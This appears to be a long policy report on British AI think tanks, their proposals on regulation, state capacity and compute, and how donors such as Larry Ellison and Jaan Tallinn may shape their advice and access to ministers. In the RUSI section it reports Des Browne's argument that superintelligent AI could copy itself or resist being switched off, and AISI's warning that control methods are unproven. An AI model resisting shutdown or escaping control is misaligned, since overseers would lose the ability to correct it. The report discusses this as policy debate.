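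According to City AM, Onward complained that "under-resourced" and "overstretched" regulators had created a "web of complexity", and proposed that ministers should be able to call in and overrule their decisions to help innovation. But a minister could also use this power to block a product that a regulator had approved, so investors might find the system less predictable even if decisions were faster.

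### Policy Exchange's plan and its Labour supporter

Policy Exchange has concentrated on the machinery of government. In *Government in the Age of Superintelligence*, de Minckwitz (2025) argues that the state's institutions are too slow for the technology they have to manage. Superintelligence usually means AI that outperforms people at almost every intellectual task. William Hague, Blair's co-author on the Sentinel proposal, wrote the paper's foreword.

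City AM's *Government urged to add AI minister to every department* describes the main proposals. Each department would have its own AI minister, and these ministers would form a council that wrote rolling five- and ten-year plans. Senior officials would have to take AI training. An Office for Superintelligence would give public bodies expert guidance and audit how well government had prepared. It would be modelled on the Office for Budget Responsibility, the independent watchdog that produces the official economic and public finance forecasts.

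The council would help Kanishka Narayan, who is responsible for AI in public services but has little power over the departments that run them. The new office resembles the outside institute that CLTR wanted to see check the government's plans for extreme risks. The comparison with the OBR is imperfect, since chancellors respect the OBR largely because investors do. When Liz Truss's government announced large tax cuts without an OBR forecast in 2022, the price of government debt fell sharply within days. If a minister ignored a critical report on preparations for superintelligence, the pressure to respond would have to come from Parliament or the press rather than investors.

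The report had supporters from both main parties. Oliver Dowden endorsed it, as did Simon Case, the former head of the civil service, and Narayan, then a Labour backbencher who had worked on the party's technology policy. Narayan became the junior AI minister three months later. His endorsement shows that a Labour politician at the centre of AI policy liked a Conservative-leaning plan, though it did not commit the government to anything.

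### Where the split does not follow party lines

| Question | Think tanks and writers near Labour | Conservative-leaning and free-market think tanks |
|---|---|---|
| A law on frontier AI | Powell and Jung want compulsory audits of high-risk products | Axiotes and Bolland want permissive rules and more safety research; Onward wants ministers to be able to overrule regulators |
| Gains from automation | IPPR wants a duty to consult, a retraining levy and a public stake; Otto wants tax and welfare reform | The Adam Smith Institute relies on growth; Onward warned of harm to creative and professional jobs |
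| State investment | Powell and Jung would steer it towards public goals; Shearer and Davies want different ownership | Onward proposed a state-owned model; Axiotes and Bolland proposed reserved compute |

The disagreement in the middle row is the closest to an ordinary argument between left and right. Someone who thinks growth eventually reaches most people will see little need for a levy or a public dividend, and evidence about AI alone is unlikely to change their mind.

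The sharpest disagreement over regulators is between Labour's think tank and Labour's ministers. Nvidia has about 80% of the market for AI chips, and three companies dominate cloud computing. Powell and Jung want the Competition and Markets Authority to use the powers it gained in 2024 to set rules for dominant firms before they do harm. They complain that the government has instead told the regulator to favour investment and replaced its chair with a former Amazon executive. The new chair, Doug Gurr, formerly chaired the Turing. The head of the regulator's cloud inquiry resigned over the slow pace of change.

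A Labour government that puts pressure on a regulator to attract investment is acting much as Onward would like. Powell and Jung think European governments could resist pressure from technology companies by enforcing their competition rules together, because no company would abandon the whole European market. Britain would then have to work with the EU against American companies while asking them to build data centres in Britain.

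## What do non-party institutes add on the state, growth and security?

Institutes without party ties mostly know less about frontier AI than CLTR does, and all have far fewer staff than TBI. They offer detailed knowledge of government departments, economic data, and contacts in defence and diplomacy. The Institute for Government (IfG) and Re:State concentrate on how the state works. Re:State was called Reform until 2025 and has no connection with the party Reform UK, though it holds events at that party's conference as well as at those of Labour, the Conservatives and the Liberal Democrats.

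### Who should own AI policy?

Dunlop argued that Burnham should have given DSIT more backing instead of abolishing it, since one department could consider AI alongside other new technologies and the government's digital services. Her IfG colleague Thomas, in *Burnham is right to create an Office of the Prime Minister*, welcomed another part of the reorganisation, a stronger office for the prime minister, which an IfG commission had recommended in 2024. The two views are compatible, because a prime minister may need a bigger office to get departments to act, and the government's engineers may still work better in their own department.

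The Institute for Government's own evidence makes DSIT harder to defend, though. Dunlop thought in July that the department was starting to establish itself, but six months earlier *Whitehall Monitor 2026*, the institute's annual study of the civil service, had doubted that DSIT could turn its plans into real change. The government's interim chief digital officer had left, and DSIT did not intend to appoint a replacement. The directors general for AI and for digital technology were both temporary. This supports Dunlop's case for more backing, but it also helps to explain why a new prime minister might have lost patience.

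The new arrangement is no clearer. According to Tech Policy Press' *Burnham’s first week redraws the map of UK tech governance*, the business department oversees AI adoption and preparedness, while AISI answers to the centre of government, and it is unclear how much of this Narayan supervises from day to day. Cyprus Mail's *UK urged to build domestic tech capabilities or lose AI sovereignty* (2026) reported that the Council for Science and Technology wrote to him in October recommending a single government lead on AI sovereignty. The council, which advises the government on science, evidently thought it was still unsettled who was in charge three months into the new structure.

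Re:State once proposed creating a Government Data and AI Service, led by a chief AI officer, inside the Central Digital and Data Office (Horton, 2024, *Think tank calls for Government “rewire” on AI*). Ministers merged that office into the Government Digital Service about four months later.

Re:State's *The Scaling State*, published in October 2026, puts more weight on how government funds and buys technology. In a 2025 government review, only one in five respondents thought the funding model allowed effective investment in digital services. Re:State's 20 ideas include an annual Technology Statement and an independent Office for Technology Assessment. The annual statement could give MPs a set time to ask what had happened to the previous year's pilots, which would be useful whichever department was responsible for AI.

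### What departments lack

The IfG's figures show how far departments are from being able to use AI well:

- Digital and data specialists make up 5.3% of the civil service, compared with 8–12% of staff in regulated private industries.
- Only seven of the core departments have a digital leader on their executive committee.
- One in five senior civil servants say they have the digital skills that government expects of them.
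- About 80 old computer systems still in use in March 2025 posed a critical cyber security risk.

Starmer promised that one in ten civil servants would work in technology and digital roles within five years. The civil service has about 520,000 staff, so this would require roughly 24,000 more specialists. The apprenticeship scheme he announced aims for 2,000 apprentices by 2030, less than a tenth of that number. To fill the remaining roles, the government would have to retrain existing staff or recruit from companies that usually pay more.

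Old IT systems may be a bigger obstacle to using AI than staffing. Departments outsourced most of their software development, and as the systems aged, fewer people could maintain them and suppliers could charge more. These systems still hold much of the data that AI needs. The Institute for Government warns that adding AI to them could make departments even more dependent on the suppliers. *Public sector reform ‘will stall’ without legacy IT overhaul* (Horton, 2026) reports that Re:State calls the old systems a "deadweight" and blames them on decades of underinvestment.

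*What opportunities does AI present for the civil service?* (Bowie, 2026) quotes an example from Anthony Finkelstein, a former chief scientific adviser for national security. An AI tool did well in a pilot, but putting it into regular use meant changing several connected systems, and nobody could say what the changes would break or who was responsible for the risk. TBI's estimates concern the tasks a model can do, whereas the obstacles in this case lay outside the model.

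### What trials in the civil service found

The government has estimated that digital technology, including AI, could save £45 billion. The IfG calls the basis for this figure "ambiguous at best", and looked for better evidence in four official evaluations of AI tools. Two covered Microsoft's Copilot assistant, one in several departments and one in the business department. The others covered assistants for programmers, and tools that summarised asylum cases and searched asylum policy.

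All four reported time savings. In the cross-government trial, 72% of users said Copilot made them more productive, and 39% of the programmers said they would be less productive without their assistant. But the users were judging their own productivity. In an early 2025 experiment by METR, an American organisation that measures AI capabilities, experienced programmers took longer with AI yet believed they had been faster. AI tools have improved since then, but the result is still a good reason to distrust people's own estimates.

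The business department's evaluators found no robust evidence that the time saved was raising productivity. This casts some doubt on TBI's £37 billion estimate, which depends on government making use of that time, though one department's trial doesn't disprove it. According to Markson (2026), *Public sector AI productivity claims 'require more robust evidence'*, the Ada Lovelace Institute made a related complaint in May that a single estimate can help to justify spending billions and reshaping thousands of jobs.

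Staff surveys suggest the savings are still small. Bowie reports that about 26% of civil servants say AI saves them more than an hour a week, while 71% expect it to change their job significantly within five years. TBI estimated that fuller use of AI could save a fifth of working time, or more than seven hours in a 37-hour week. Both figures could be right, because the survey measures current use. The savings are lowest in departments with many front-line staff, because work coaches, for example, still have to meet every claimant.

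Narrower tools have done better. Government press officers built Assist to draft their own material and trained everyone who used it. By May 2025, 70% of eligible staff had adopted it. A Ministry of Justice tool summarised more than 150,000 probation meetings and saved over 25,000 hours, or about ten minutes a meeting. That gives officers more time with people on probation but probably won't reduce the payroll.

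AI could also raise the government's costs. A senior official, whom Bowie gives a pseudonym, expects companies to offer to get people every benefit they are entitled to in return for a small share of the money. Websites that write appeals against parking tickets already work this way. Many people never claim what they are owed, and government budgets implicitly rely on that. The prediction is speculative and comes from an anonymous source, but counting officials' tasks would not reveal this possible cost.

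### Electricity, planning and young workers

The Centre for British Progress, formerly UK Day One, studies what stops Britain from building. Workplace Insight's *Britain’s AI ambitions face delays from planning and energy challenges, report warns* summarises the centre's *Unblocking AI Growth Zones*, which argues that planning rules, environmental approvals and the electricity grid could delay or stop data centres to which investors have committed more than £30 billion. The centre's paper warns against delay, citing forecasts that the largest technology companies would raise their annual spending on compute from $375 billion to $1.2 trillion by 2029.

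Delay matters to an investor, whose customers may sign up elsewhere. It matters less to the country if demand grows as fast as in those forecasts, because a data centre that opened late would still have users. The case for speed is stronger for grid improvements, which help other industries whether or not AI companies keep spending.

The cross-party Social Market Foundation examined the same obstacles in February 2025 and estimated that powering a 100-megawatt data centre would cost four times as much in Britain as in its comparison case, as Current News' *Calls for renewable energy to support AI* reported. A site that drew 100 megawatts all year would use 876,000 megawatt-hours, so an extra £50 per megawatt-hour would add about £44 million to its annual bill. The foundation recommended building a fleet of small nuclear reactors, which might lower the cost of each, but they will not be ready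 in time for a building race that ends in 2029.

The Resolution Foundation, which studies living standards, has the data to check some of the predictions about jobs. Its *Policy makers need to focus on forgotten driver of Britain’s jobs downturn* (2025) attributes the whole fall in employment over the previous year to higher unemployment rather than to people leaving the workforce, and finds that young people suffered most. It draws partly on tax records because the official Labour Force Survey has become unreliable.

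The labour market had improved a little by early 2026. According to the Resolution Foundation's *Labour market had surprisingly sprightly start to the year* (2026), the number of jobs had risen for three months in a row and wages were growing 0.4% faster than prices. But youth unemployment was at its highest rate in a decade. Ruth Curtice, the foundation's chief executive, also pointed to the rise in youth unemployment when she considered the data on AI in *Jobs-pocalypse or productivi-splosion?* (2026).

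AI is one possible cause, since IPPR and TBI both expected it to affect entry-level office work first. Another is that young people became more expensive to hire in April 2025, when employers' National Insurance and the minimum wage for young adults both rose. Tax records show who has a job and what it pays, but not which tasks it involves. A better test would compare young people in jobs that AI can largely do, such as customer support, with those in jobs it can't, such as bar work. If AI were the main cause, the first group should have done much worse.

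The wage figures can't settle the argument about growth either, because the small gain TBI expected by 2030 would be almost impossible to distinguish from the economy's normal fluctuations.

### Chatham House's advice to Burnham

The foreign policy institute Chatham House published *What the UK government should do on AI and tech policy* on 13 July 2026, a week before Burnham took office. It connects Britain's access to AI with the rest of the country's relationship with America. Washington had temporarily limited access to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos 5, and a technology deal that had promised £150 billion of investment was reportedly on hold. Britain had kept its digital services tax and banned under-16s from social media, and the American embassy had warned that the ban would burden American companies. CLTR and TBI have also written about losing access to AI, but Chatham House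 is better placed to judge how a quarrel over tax or children's safety might contribute to that loss.

It recommends that Britain have enough computing power on its own soil, and under its own control, for critical inference. It advises against trying to build more than America or China, because money is limited, energy is expensive and data centres are unpopular. Inference means running a trained model, for example to summarise a hospital patient's notes, and it needs far less compute than training a frontier model. Startups, universities and a technology project shared with other middle powers would use any spare capacity.

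This aim is more precise than a share of the world's compute, but Chatham House doesn't say which services are critical or how much capacity they need. The spare capacity would also need firm rules. If startups ran their products on it in normal times, the government would have to be able to reclaim it within hours when a foreign supplier cut off hospitals, and the startups' customers would then lose their service.

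Chatham House also wants the government to find out what stops British factories and laboratories from using AI, make safe use of NHS data, and treat digital identity as basic infrastructure. It wants Britain to share the cost of technology with allies. If NATO members agreed common standards for cloud computing, they could buy together and change supplier more easily. That would make them less dependent on any single company, but not on America, which is NATO's largest member and home to the biggest cloud providers. A project with European and Commonwealth countries would offer more protection if the partners agreed beforehand how to share capacity in case they all lost access on the same day.

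### RUSI and the case for banning superintelligence

The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI) specialises in defence and security, and some of its work relevant to AI policy concerns hostile information campaigns. RUSI's *Burnham’s Opportunity to Rethink Information Resilience* treats the end of DSIT as a chance to reconsider how Britain protects itself from such campaigns. It also notes complaints that the reorganisation would waste time and complicate the government's relations with industry.

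RUSI also publishes commentary by former ministers and officers for a defence audience. In 2026 it published *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, a guest commentary by Des Browne, Labour's Defence Secretary from 2006 to 2008. The article carries a note that the views are his and not RUSI's. Browne had already endorsed CLTR's *Future Proof* in 2021.

Browne compares superintelligent AI with nuclear weapons and thinks it more dangerous in that, unlike a bomb, it could improve itself, copy itself or resist being switched off. Before the first nuclear test in 1945, some scientists feared that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and they went ahead only after calculating that this was extremely unlikely. He argues that leading AI scientists have made no such calculation and see no way to control systems cleverer than people. He wants Britain to ban the development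 of superintelligence at home and then persuade other states to join a worldwide ban. He would lift the ban only when scientists agreed that development was safe and the public supported it.

AISI's letter to Burnham in November partly supports Browne. In it, AISI warned that there was no reliable evidence that existing methods could control much more powerful AI, according to UA.News' *British PM to create AI committee*. This is weaker than Browne's claim, because unproven methods may still work, but that possibility would be a poor basis for going ahead.

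The ban itself is harder to defend. Britain has too little compute to train the largest models, so a national ban would mainly affect researchers at companies such as Google DeepMind, who could continue the work in California. Browne argues that no state gains from a technology that nobody can control. A government that believed it could control superintelligence, or that its rival was about to build it, would not accept this. Inspectors would also need something to measure, such as the compute used in training, because nobody can be sure from an unfinished model whether it will be superintelligent. Arms control treaties have faced similar problems of trust and inspection, and Browne has experience of disarmament, but he does not explain how his ban would solve them.

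### Borrowed expertise

Like Browne, who relies on the judgement of AI scientists, the institutes get much of their knowledge of frontier AI from others. The Institute for Government held two private roundtables in 2024 with Scott Logic, a software consultancy, on its research into AI in Whitehall. Re:State's *AI and the productivity revolution in government* (Eke and Hill, 2025) drew on four roundtables with senior figures in AI adoption. Such people know the practical obstacles, but many also have a career or a product that depends on AI doing well. The Social Market Foundation's *Smart government* (Robinson and Salutin, 2025) used Freedom of Information requests to find out what the civil service was doing with AI. This method avoids relying on people with a stake in selling AI, but it can reveal only what departments have written down.

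The Institute for Government's *Policy making in the era of artificial intelligence*, from early 2025, shows both the strengths and weaknesses of this approach. It identifies a problem that someone who knew only the technology could easily miss. Junior officials learn a subject by gathering and summarising evidence, the work that language models do fastest. If models take over that work, the civil service may run short of people who know enough to spot a model's mistakes. The paper suggests reserving some basic tasks for junior staff while testing other ways to train them, such as apprenticeships or front-line placements.

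The paper is less reliable on what AI can do. It repeats a claim by the head of Goldman Sachs that AI can draft 95% of a stock-market filing in minutes, and McKinsey's praise for its own chatbot. A year later the IfG warned departments about self-reported savings. The paper also lists ChatGPT's lack of information about recent events as a limit, although it could already search the web. Seven outside readers commented on the drafts, including Tom Westgarth, an AI policy adviser at TBI, whom the paper also quotes.

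## Who pays for this research, and does the money shape the advice?

Ministers had leverage over the Turing because the government provided most of its funding, and critics of CLTR and TBI think private donors have similar leverage over those organisations. These critics often treat three claims as one: that funders choose the research subjects, that they change the conclusions, and that their money buys access to ministers. Each claim needs its own evidence, because a donor can fund research on AI in hospitals without changing its findings, and a company can pay to sit beside a minister without funding any research.

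### What each organisation lives on

| Organisation | Income | Main sources |
|---|---|---|
| TBI | $161.3 million (2024) | Governments that pay for advice, Larry Ellison's foundation, companies |
| The Turing | £45 million (year to March 2024) | Mostly government, including EPSRC's core grant |
| IPPR and Policy Exchange | About £4.3 million each (2023–24) | Donations and grants |
| CLTR | Over £2 million a year (press figure) | Jaan Tallinn and other philanthropists |

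The figures for IPPR and Policy Exchange come from *Larry Ellison’s £257m bet on Tony Blair*, by Geoghegan, Bulman and Amin, part of a 2025 investigation into TBI. Both think tanks are charities, so they must publish accounts, but charity law does not require them to name their donors. If a think tank keeps the names private, outsiders cannot test whether its donors influence it.

The Turing's core grant, now about £20 million a year, would cover a little under half of the income in the table. Defence and security bodies also pay for projects.

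Ellison's gifts to TBI are easier to trace than most, because American foundations have to disclose their grants. Lighthouse Reports (2025), a newsroom that worked on the investigation, combined those records with TBI's accounts. It found that Ellison gave $130 million between 2021 and 2023 and has since pledged another $218 million. TBI's turnover in those three years was about $347 million, so the $130 million equalled a little over a third of it.

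That makes it hard to accept the claim in *The silent coup* (Dunn, 2026), a New Statesman report on AI in Westminster, that Ellison's foundation "primarily" funds TBI. *What does the Tony Blair Institute actually do?*, a hostile opinion piece by Hughes, says instead that TBI made most of its $121 million in 2022 by advising foreign governments, including Arab monarchies. The arithmetic fits Hughes's account better. TBI's summary of its 2024 accounts doesn't settle the matter, because it gives turnover as a single figure without separating fees from gifts.

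Ellison's share may have grown since. Kindora's *The Larry Ellison Foundation*, a profile in a database of grant-makers, lists a gift to TBI of almost $70 million in 2025, equal to 43% of TBI's 2024 turnover. TBI ended 2024 with $33.1 million in reserves, about ten weeks' spending. TBI's managers would know, without any instruction from Ellison, that if a gift of that size stopped and they cut nothing, the reserves would run out in under six months.

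### What Oracle could gain

Oracle, Ellison's company, began as a database business and now sells computing power and storage over the internet. According to Observer's *How Larry Ellison is Quietly Shaping the Future of A.I., Social Media* (2026), Oracle's revenue in the three months to February 2026 was $17.2 billion, including $8.9 billion from cloud services, which grew 44% from a year earlier. Ellison has argued publicly that governments should unify their data so that AI systems can use it. A government that did so would probably need to buy more of what Oracle sells.

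Oracle received £1.1 billion in revenue from the British public sector between the start of 2022 and the autumn of 2025, according to procurement data cited by Geoghegan and colleagues. That is about £290 million a year, well under 1% of Oracle's worldwide revenue. Since this is revenue rather than profit, the £257 million given or pledged to TBI would be an extravagant way for Ellison to get more British contracts if that were all he wanted.

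Health data could be worth much more. The NHS has records of a whole population going back to 1948, and one estimate puts their commercial value at up to £10 billion a year. Any foreign government that TBI advises might also become an Oracle customer. Oracle therefore has a commercial interest, though that doesn't show why Ellison gave the money.

### CLTR's donors

Novara Media's *Effective Altruism Is Infiltrating UK Politics and It's Time We Woke Up*, a critical account from a left-wing outlet, reports that CLTR has received over £2 million a year, a substantial part of it from Jaan Tallinn, a founder of Skype, and Sam Harris, an American writer and podcaster. On these figures, TBI is roughly sixty times as large.

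In September 2023 POLITICO published Laurie Clarke's *How Silicon Valley doomers are shaping Rishi Sunak's AI plans*, the best-known account of effective altruists around the Bletchley summit. Clarke identified Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund as CLTR's main funder. Tallinn also co-founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, CLTR's ally at Cambridge. He was an early investor in DeepMind and is a former director of the company. CLTR has also received some public money from AISI, which paid for its Observatory of AI incidents.

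CLTR may depend on one donor's goodwill even more than TBI does. But Tallinn has no product like Oracle's to sell to the NHS. He is mainly interested in the cause, though donors who care about a cause can be just as attached to a particular answer as donors with a commercial interest.

### Do funders choose the subjects?

To show that funding shaped an organisation's advice, we would want evidence that its work changed after the money arrived, and some reason to think it would not have changed anyway. The evidence on the Tony Blair Institute comes close. In 2020 it offered technology-related support in one in five of the countries it worked in. By 2022, the year after Ellison's large gifts began, it did so in more than four in five. By 2024 it described over 90% of its projects as driven by technology.

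The pandemic also made every government want digital health records and vaccine databases, and Blair has long believed in the political importance of technology. But TBI could hardly have grown from about 200 staff to more than 900 on his enthusiasm alone. Former staff told the journalists that the Nairobi office once did a broad range of work and ended up mostly promoting Oracle's technology. Kenyan officials heard the pitch so often, one recalled, that they joked about "Uncle Larry".

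One exception is TBI's AI Incubator, which Ellison was going to fund before deciding not to, according to unnamed sources cited by Geoghegan and colleagues. TBI built it anyway with money from elsewhere in the organisation. If that is right, Ellison's money made a technology institute possible, but he did not approve every project in it.

CLTR's founders, by contrast, already wanted to work on extreme risks when they looked for donors who agreed with them. Haydn Belfield, a Cambridge researcher who calls himself an effective altruist, told Clarke that such groups had been petitioning government for years about pandemics, nuclear weapons and AI. He didn't think they had got better at it, only that "the world's gotten worse."

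Donors can still change a debate without changing anybody's mind. Suppose six groups study AI in hospitals, and one, which favours a single national database, receives a hundred times as much money as each of the others. All six go on writing what they believe, but the minister hears about the database far more often than about the alternatives.

Clarke found that donors linked to effective altruism had funded three of the four research partners the Frontier AI Taskforce announced in September 2023. One, the Center for AI Safety, had received $5.2 million from Open Philanthropy, a foundation set up by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Ministers who wanted outsiders to test models for dangerous behaviour had few choices besides the AI companies and the groups these donors had funded. This gave the donors influence over which risks the Taskforce could study first, even if none of them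 ever spoke to a minister.

The Turing needs less detective work, because Kyle's letter told it in public which subject its main funder preferred.

### Does the money change the conclusions?

This is the most serious of the three claims and the hardest to prove. Good evidence would be an instruction from a donor, a draft that changed after the donor saw it, or a recommendation that contradicts the facts in the same paper.

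The 2025 investigation drew on interviews with 29 current and former TBI staff, most of whom did not want to be named. Two recalled that sections on risk began to disappear from a draft report. Others described joint retreats with Oracle and said Oracle's staff arranged meetings with them to "scope out opportunities". One called the work "tech sales and tech PR".

Marvin Akuagwuagwu worked for the Tony Blair Institute (TBI) in 2022 and 2023, analysing data on Covid vaccine delivery. He said that senior colleagues dismissed his warnings about unreliable electricity and weak cyber security when TBI was bringing new technology to African countries. "You have to downplay those negative things," he told Lighthouse Reports.

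There are enough similar accounts to take them seriously, but they are mostly about TBI's consultancy work abroad, and staff who left unhappily may remember the worst of it. One of the stranger documents, a draft AI policy for Ethiopia, proposed trials of self-driving cars while the country was close to civil war. It dates from 2020, before Ellison's large gifts, so TBI could put too much faith in technology without them.

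The best evidence for Britain is an August 2024 paper on the NHS, in which TBI found "good reasons" for building new digital health records on an existing system run by Oracle, and called using a platform run by Oracle's rival Palantir "a controversial option". A later paper recommended linking data from the NHS, the tax authority and the Department for Work and Pensions, which are all Oracle clients. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because Oracle has so many government clients that almost any plan to join up data would include some of them.

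The journalists also point to a conversation in Dubai in February 2025, when Ellison told Blair that the NHS's data was too "fragmented". Two weeks later TBI published a report calling Britain's data infrastructure "fragmented and unfit for purpose". The timing looks bad, but two weeks is too short to plan a national data library, and TBI had already proposed a single point of access to NHS data in May 2024. Blair had also praised the idea of health records "stored in one place" in a 2022 video for Oracle. The two men had evidently agreed for years, which explains the similar wording at least as well as pressure from Ellison does.

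Many people with no stake in Oracle also want the NHS to make better use of its data, including Cori Crider of the Future of Tech Institute, one of the critics in the investigation. She objects that what suits Ellison "may not be best for the NHS". An independent reviewer could test this by comparing the cost and performance of the systems TBI discussed. If a rival's system was cheaper and worked as well, a preference for Oracle's would be much stronger grounds for suspicion than a shared adjective.

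TBI replied that it and Oracle are separate, that it does not advocate for any technology provider, and that governments alone choose their suppliers. Benedict Macon-Cooney, its chief policy strategist, has said there is "no conflict of interest, and donations are ringfenced". Agência Pública, a Brazilian newsroom that worked on the investigation, reported that Oracle declined to comment and Ellison's foundation did not respond.

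Ring-fencing answers only part of the criticism. According to Kindora's profile, the foundation gives its money for work on governance in Africa, so proper accounting could prevent that money from funding a paper on British hospitals. But whoever writes that paper still works for an institute that will want another gift in a few years, and no accounting rule can remove that incentive.

Nobody has produced comparable testimony about CLTR, and asking who would benefit from its proposals is a poor way to tell whether money shaped them. In July 2023 CLTR contributed to a paper that explored licensing the most powerful models. Licences would have restricted companies like DeepMind, in which CLTR's main donor had been an early investor. Critics said licences would help those companies by keeping smaller rivals out. The proposal could therefore be evidence of independence or of capture, depending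 on which effect was larger.

The other contributors to that paper are a better reason for concern, because they included staff of DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft, which would have needed the licences. According to a TIME profile, CLTR's Jess Whittlestone saw how working in industry exposes AI safety experts to conflicts of interest. She told Clarke that she had been pressing for more independent experts at the summit.

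Clarke's article also has weaknesses. Clarke writes that effective altruists broadly want superintelligence "at all costs", which is hard to reconcile with their support for licences. The claim that effective altruists were "scrambling" to join the Taskforce came from an unnamed researcher. The government disputed that the movement had influenced its policy, and Open Philanthropy denied that effective altruists did the AI companies' bidding, noting that many of the groups it funds wanted strong regulation.

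### Does it buy access to ministers?

The claim about access is the easiest to check, because meetings and emails leave records. Documents the journalists obtained under the Freedom of Information Act show that Blair told Kyle in a private meeting that AI was "the UK's economic future". He also encouraged Kyle to meet the Ellison Institute of Technology, a research company in Oxford that Ellison funds. In May 2025 Kyle emailed his officials to ask them to work with TBI on the national data library, and attached TBI's early work on it.

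Less than two months after Labour took office, the health department also invited Charlotte Refsum, TBI's health policy director, to help design a public consultation on GP data and digital health identity. She later joined an official working group on data and technology for the ten-year NHS plan.

All this shows that TBI had access, but not that Ellison paid for it. A former Labour prime minister can get a meeting with a Labour technology secretary who once worked as an adviser in his government. Ellison's money paid for the staff to follow up. When a minister likes an idea, somebody has to write the proposal that turns it into a project, and TBI can send one the next morning.

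TBI also sells something closer to access through its Global Network for Change. Amin and Geoghegan (2026), in *Tony Blair Institute’s $25,000 corporate network “smells like cash for access”*, used internal documents to report on the network. Membership starts at $25,000 a year and includes "networking" at party conferences and "a more active role in selected policy programmes". Members include Microsoft, Amazon, Uber, BP and AstraZeneca.

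TBI planned 21 events at Labour's 2026 conference, with about 14 ministers due to speak. The president of ServiceNow, an AI software company with several defence contracts, was to introduce a conversation with the defence secretary, Wes Streeting. Uber's British policy director was to discuss self-driving cars on a panel with the roads minister. In its programme, TBI said that the companies "supported" these events but did not mention that they were members of the network.

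TBI said it had done nothing improper, did not lobby for members and was no different from any other organisation that uses sponsorship to pay for events. Sponsored events are normal at party conferences, but TBI had never published the list of members, their fees or what they received in return, so the audience could not tell that a speaker's company was a paying member.

An unnamed source told Geoghegan (2026), in *Tony’s minor tantrum*, that at least one company had paid £500,000 to join. The Tony Blair Institute refused to answer his questions and accused him of a "partisan anti-TBI agenda".

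A hundred members paying the lowest fee would bring in $2.5 million a year, less than 2% of TBI's turnover in 2024. The network therefore gives companies little power over TBI's research as a whole, but sharing a platform with the right minister for an hour could be worth far more to them than the fee. British lobbying rules do not cover informal meetings of this kind. In July 2026 the Ethics and Integrity Commission, which advises the prime minister, recommended that government disclose informal meetings at party conferences.

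CLTR also had access, on a smaller scale. According to a CLTR memo that Clarke saw, it presented the paper on frontier regulation in Downing Street to Sunak's special advisers and two senior DSIT officials. Donors made this possible by paying CLTR's staff, which is very different from charging companies to meet ministers.

The largest AI companies can reach ministers without a think tank. Dunn reports that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, addressed Starmer's cabinet in November 2024 and told ministers that AI could bring growth and take over much of the civil service's paperwork. Ministers were receptive because they had spent two months discovering how little money they had. Simon Case, then the cabinet secretary, said on the record that the presentations persuaded them that AI was "the way out of this problem".

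### When staff change sides

People take ideas and contacts with them when they change jobs, and some of the best-connected people in British AI policy have worked in turn for a company, a think tank and the government.

| Person | Earlier role | Later role |
|---|---|---|
| Kirsty Innes | Head of TBI's digital government unit, then Labour Together, a think tank close to Starmer | Special adviser at DSIT from September 2025 |
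| Tom Westgarth | TBI | The DSIT team behind the AI Opportunities Action Plan, while TBI paid his salary |
| Laura Gilbert | Downing Street's data science team | Four months at the Ellison Institute of Technology, then TBI's AI Incubator |
| Henry de Zoete | Worked in Silicon Valley with Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI | Downing Street from 2022, later a director of AISI |
| Doug Gurr | Head of Amazon UK, then chair of the Turing | Chair of the Competition and Markets Authority |
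| George Osborne | The chancellor who announced the Turing | OpenAI |
| Rishi Sunak | The prime minister who set up the Frontier AI Taskforce | Adviser to Microsoft and Anthropic |

Osborne and Sunak raise a different concern from the others, which is that a minister who hopes for a job after politics may go easy on a future employer. Nobody would see this happen, whereas colleagues can argue with the ideas that someone brings into government from a previous employer. There is no evidence that Sunak did this. He announced the Taskforce and hosted the summit well before he left office, and Dunn reports that Nick Clegg, then at Meta, complained that all the talk of safety was putting people off AI.

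Dunn's other findings about Westminster vary in strength. He counted more than £476 million in government contracts for AI consultancy, mostly since 2022, and 60 members of the House of Lords with a declarable interest in an AI company. Others can check these figures, but they show an opportunity for influence, not that anyone used it. Most of his sources asked not to be named, including the officials who told him that a language model had written part of an Act of Parliament. A Downing Street spokesperson told him that whether AI gets developed is "not really in our hands".

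Some movement of staff between government and AI safety research is useful. Matt Clifford, Sunak's adviser, urged effective altruists at a London conference in June 2023 to consider secondments, because government and AI safety researchers knew so little about each other's work. Luke Kemp, a researcher at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk who does not call himself an effective altruist, thought the drawbacks outweighed the benefits. He told Clarke that people in his field could not act as fair regulators or scholars with "such deep connections to the bodies we're trying to regulate".

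Westgarth's secondment is the hardest of these cases to defend. He helped write the government's plan for AI while being paid by an institute that sells advice on AI and takes money from the founder of a cloud company. He may have given excellent advice, and DSIT was short of people who knew the subject. But the department could have paid him itself for a few months at trivial cost, so that he answered to only one employer.

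## Which of their proposals has the government adopted?

Tom Westgarth's secondment gives TBI a documented link to the AI Opportunities Action Plan, the Labour government's first big decision on AI. The evidence for most later decisions is thinner. A think tank proposed something, ministers later did something similar, and nobody in government said where the idea came from. It helps to grade the links:

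- Acknowledged: the government has said publicly that it acted on the proposal or advice.
- Documented contact: records show the authors working with ministers or officials on the same subject, or a minister endorsing the proposal.
- Resemblance only: the content is similar and the proposal came first.

### The AI Opportunities Action Plan

Peter Kyle asked Matt Clifford to write the AI Opportunities Action Plan soon after Labour took office in July 2024. In January 2025 the government said it would take forward all 50 of Clifford's recommendations. They covered compute, data and skills, the use of AI in public services and business, and a new unit, which became Sovereign AI, to help British AI companies grow.

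Much of this was close to what TBI had been asking for. A month after the launch, Kyle promised a "digital revolution inside government" that would make the state smaller and more efficient (*Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*), a promise that could have appeared in a TBI paper. But Clifford had advised Sunak on AI and had many ideas of his own. To show that TBI changed the plan, we would need a recommendation that Westgarth drafted, or one that appeared only after he arrived.

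The national data library is a clearer case. Kyle's email of May 2025, asking officials to work with TBI, shows that TBI had a chance to shape the library's design. But Labour had promised the library in its manifesto 11 months earlier, so TBI could have prompted the decision to build it only by persuading the party before the election.

### What happened to the AI bill

The same manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models", as quoted in LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025). The King's Speech of July 2024 repeated the intention without naming a bill. Ministers reportedly delayed the bill in early 2025 to align with the new Trump administration. In June 2025, Kyle promised a broader bill, which would also cover copyright, for the next session of Parliament. LabourList's contributor,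 who wanted the bill to outlaw the pursuit of superintelligence, blamed "competing priorities" for the delay.

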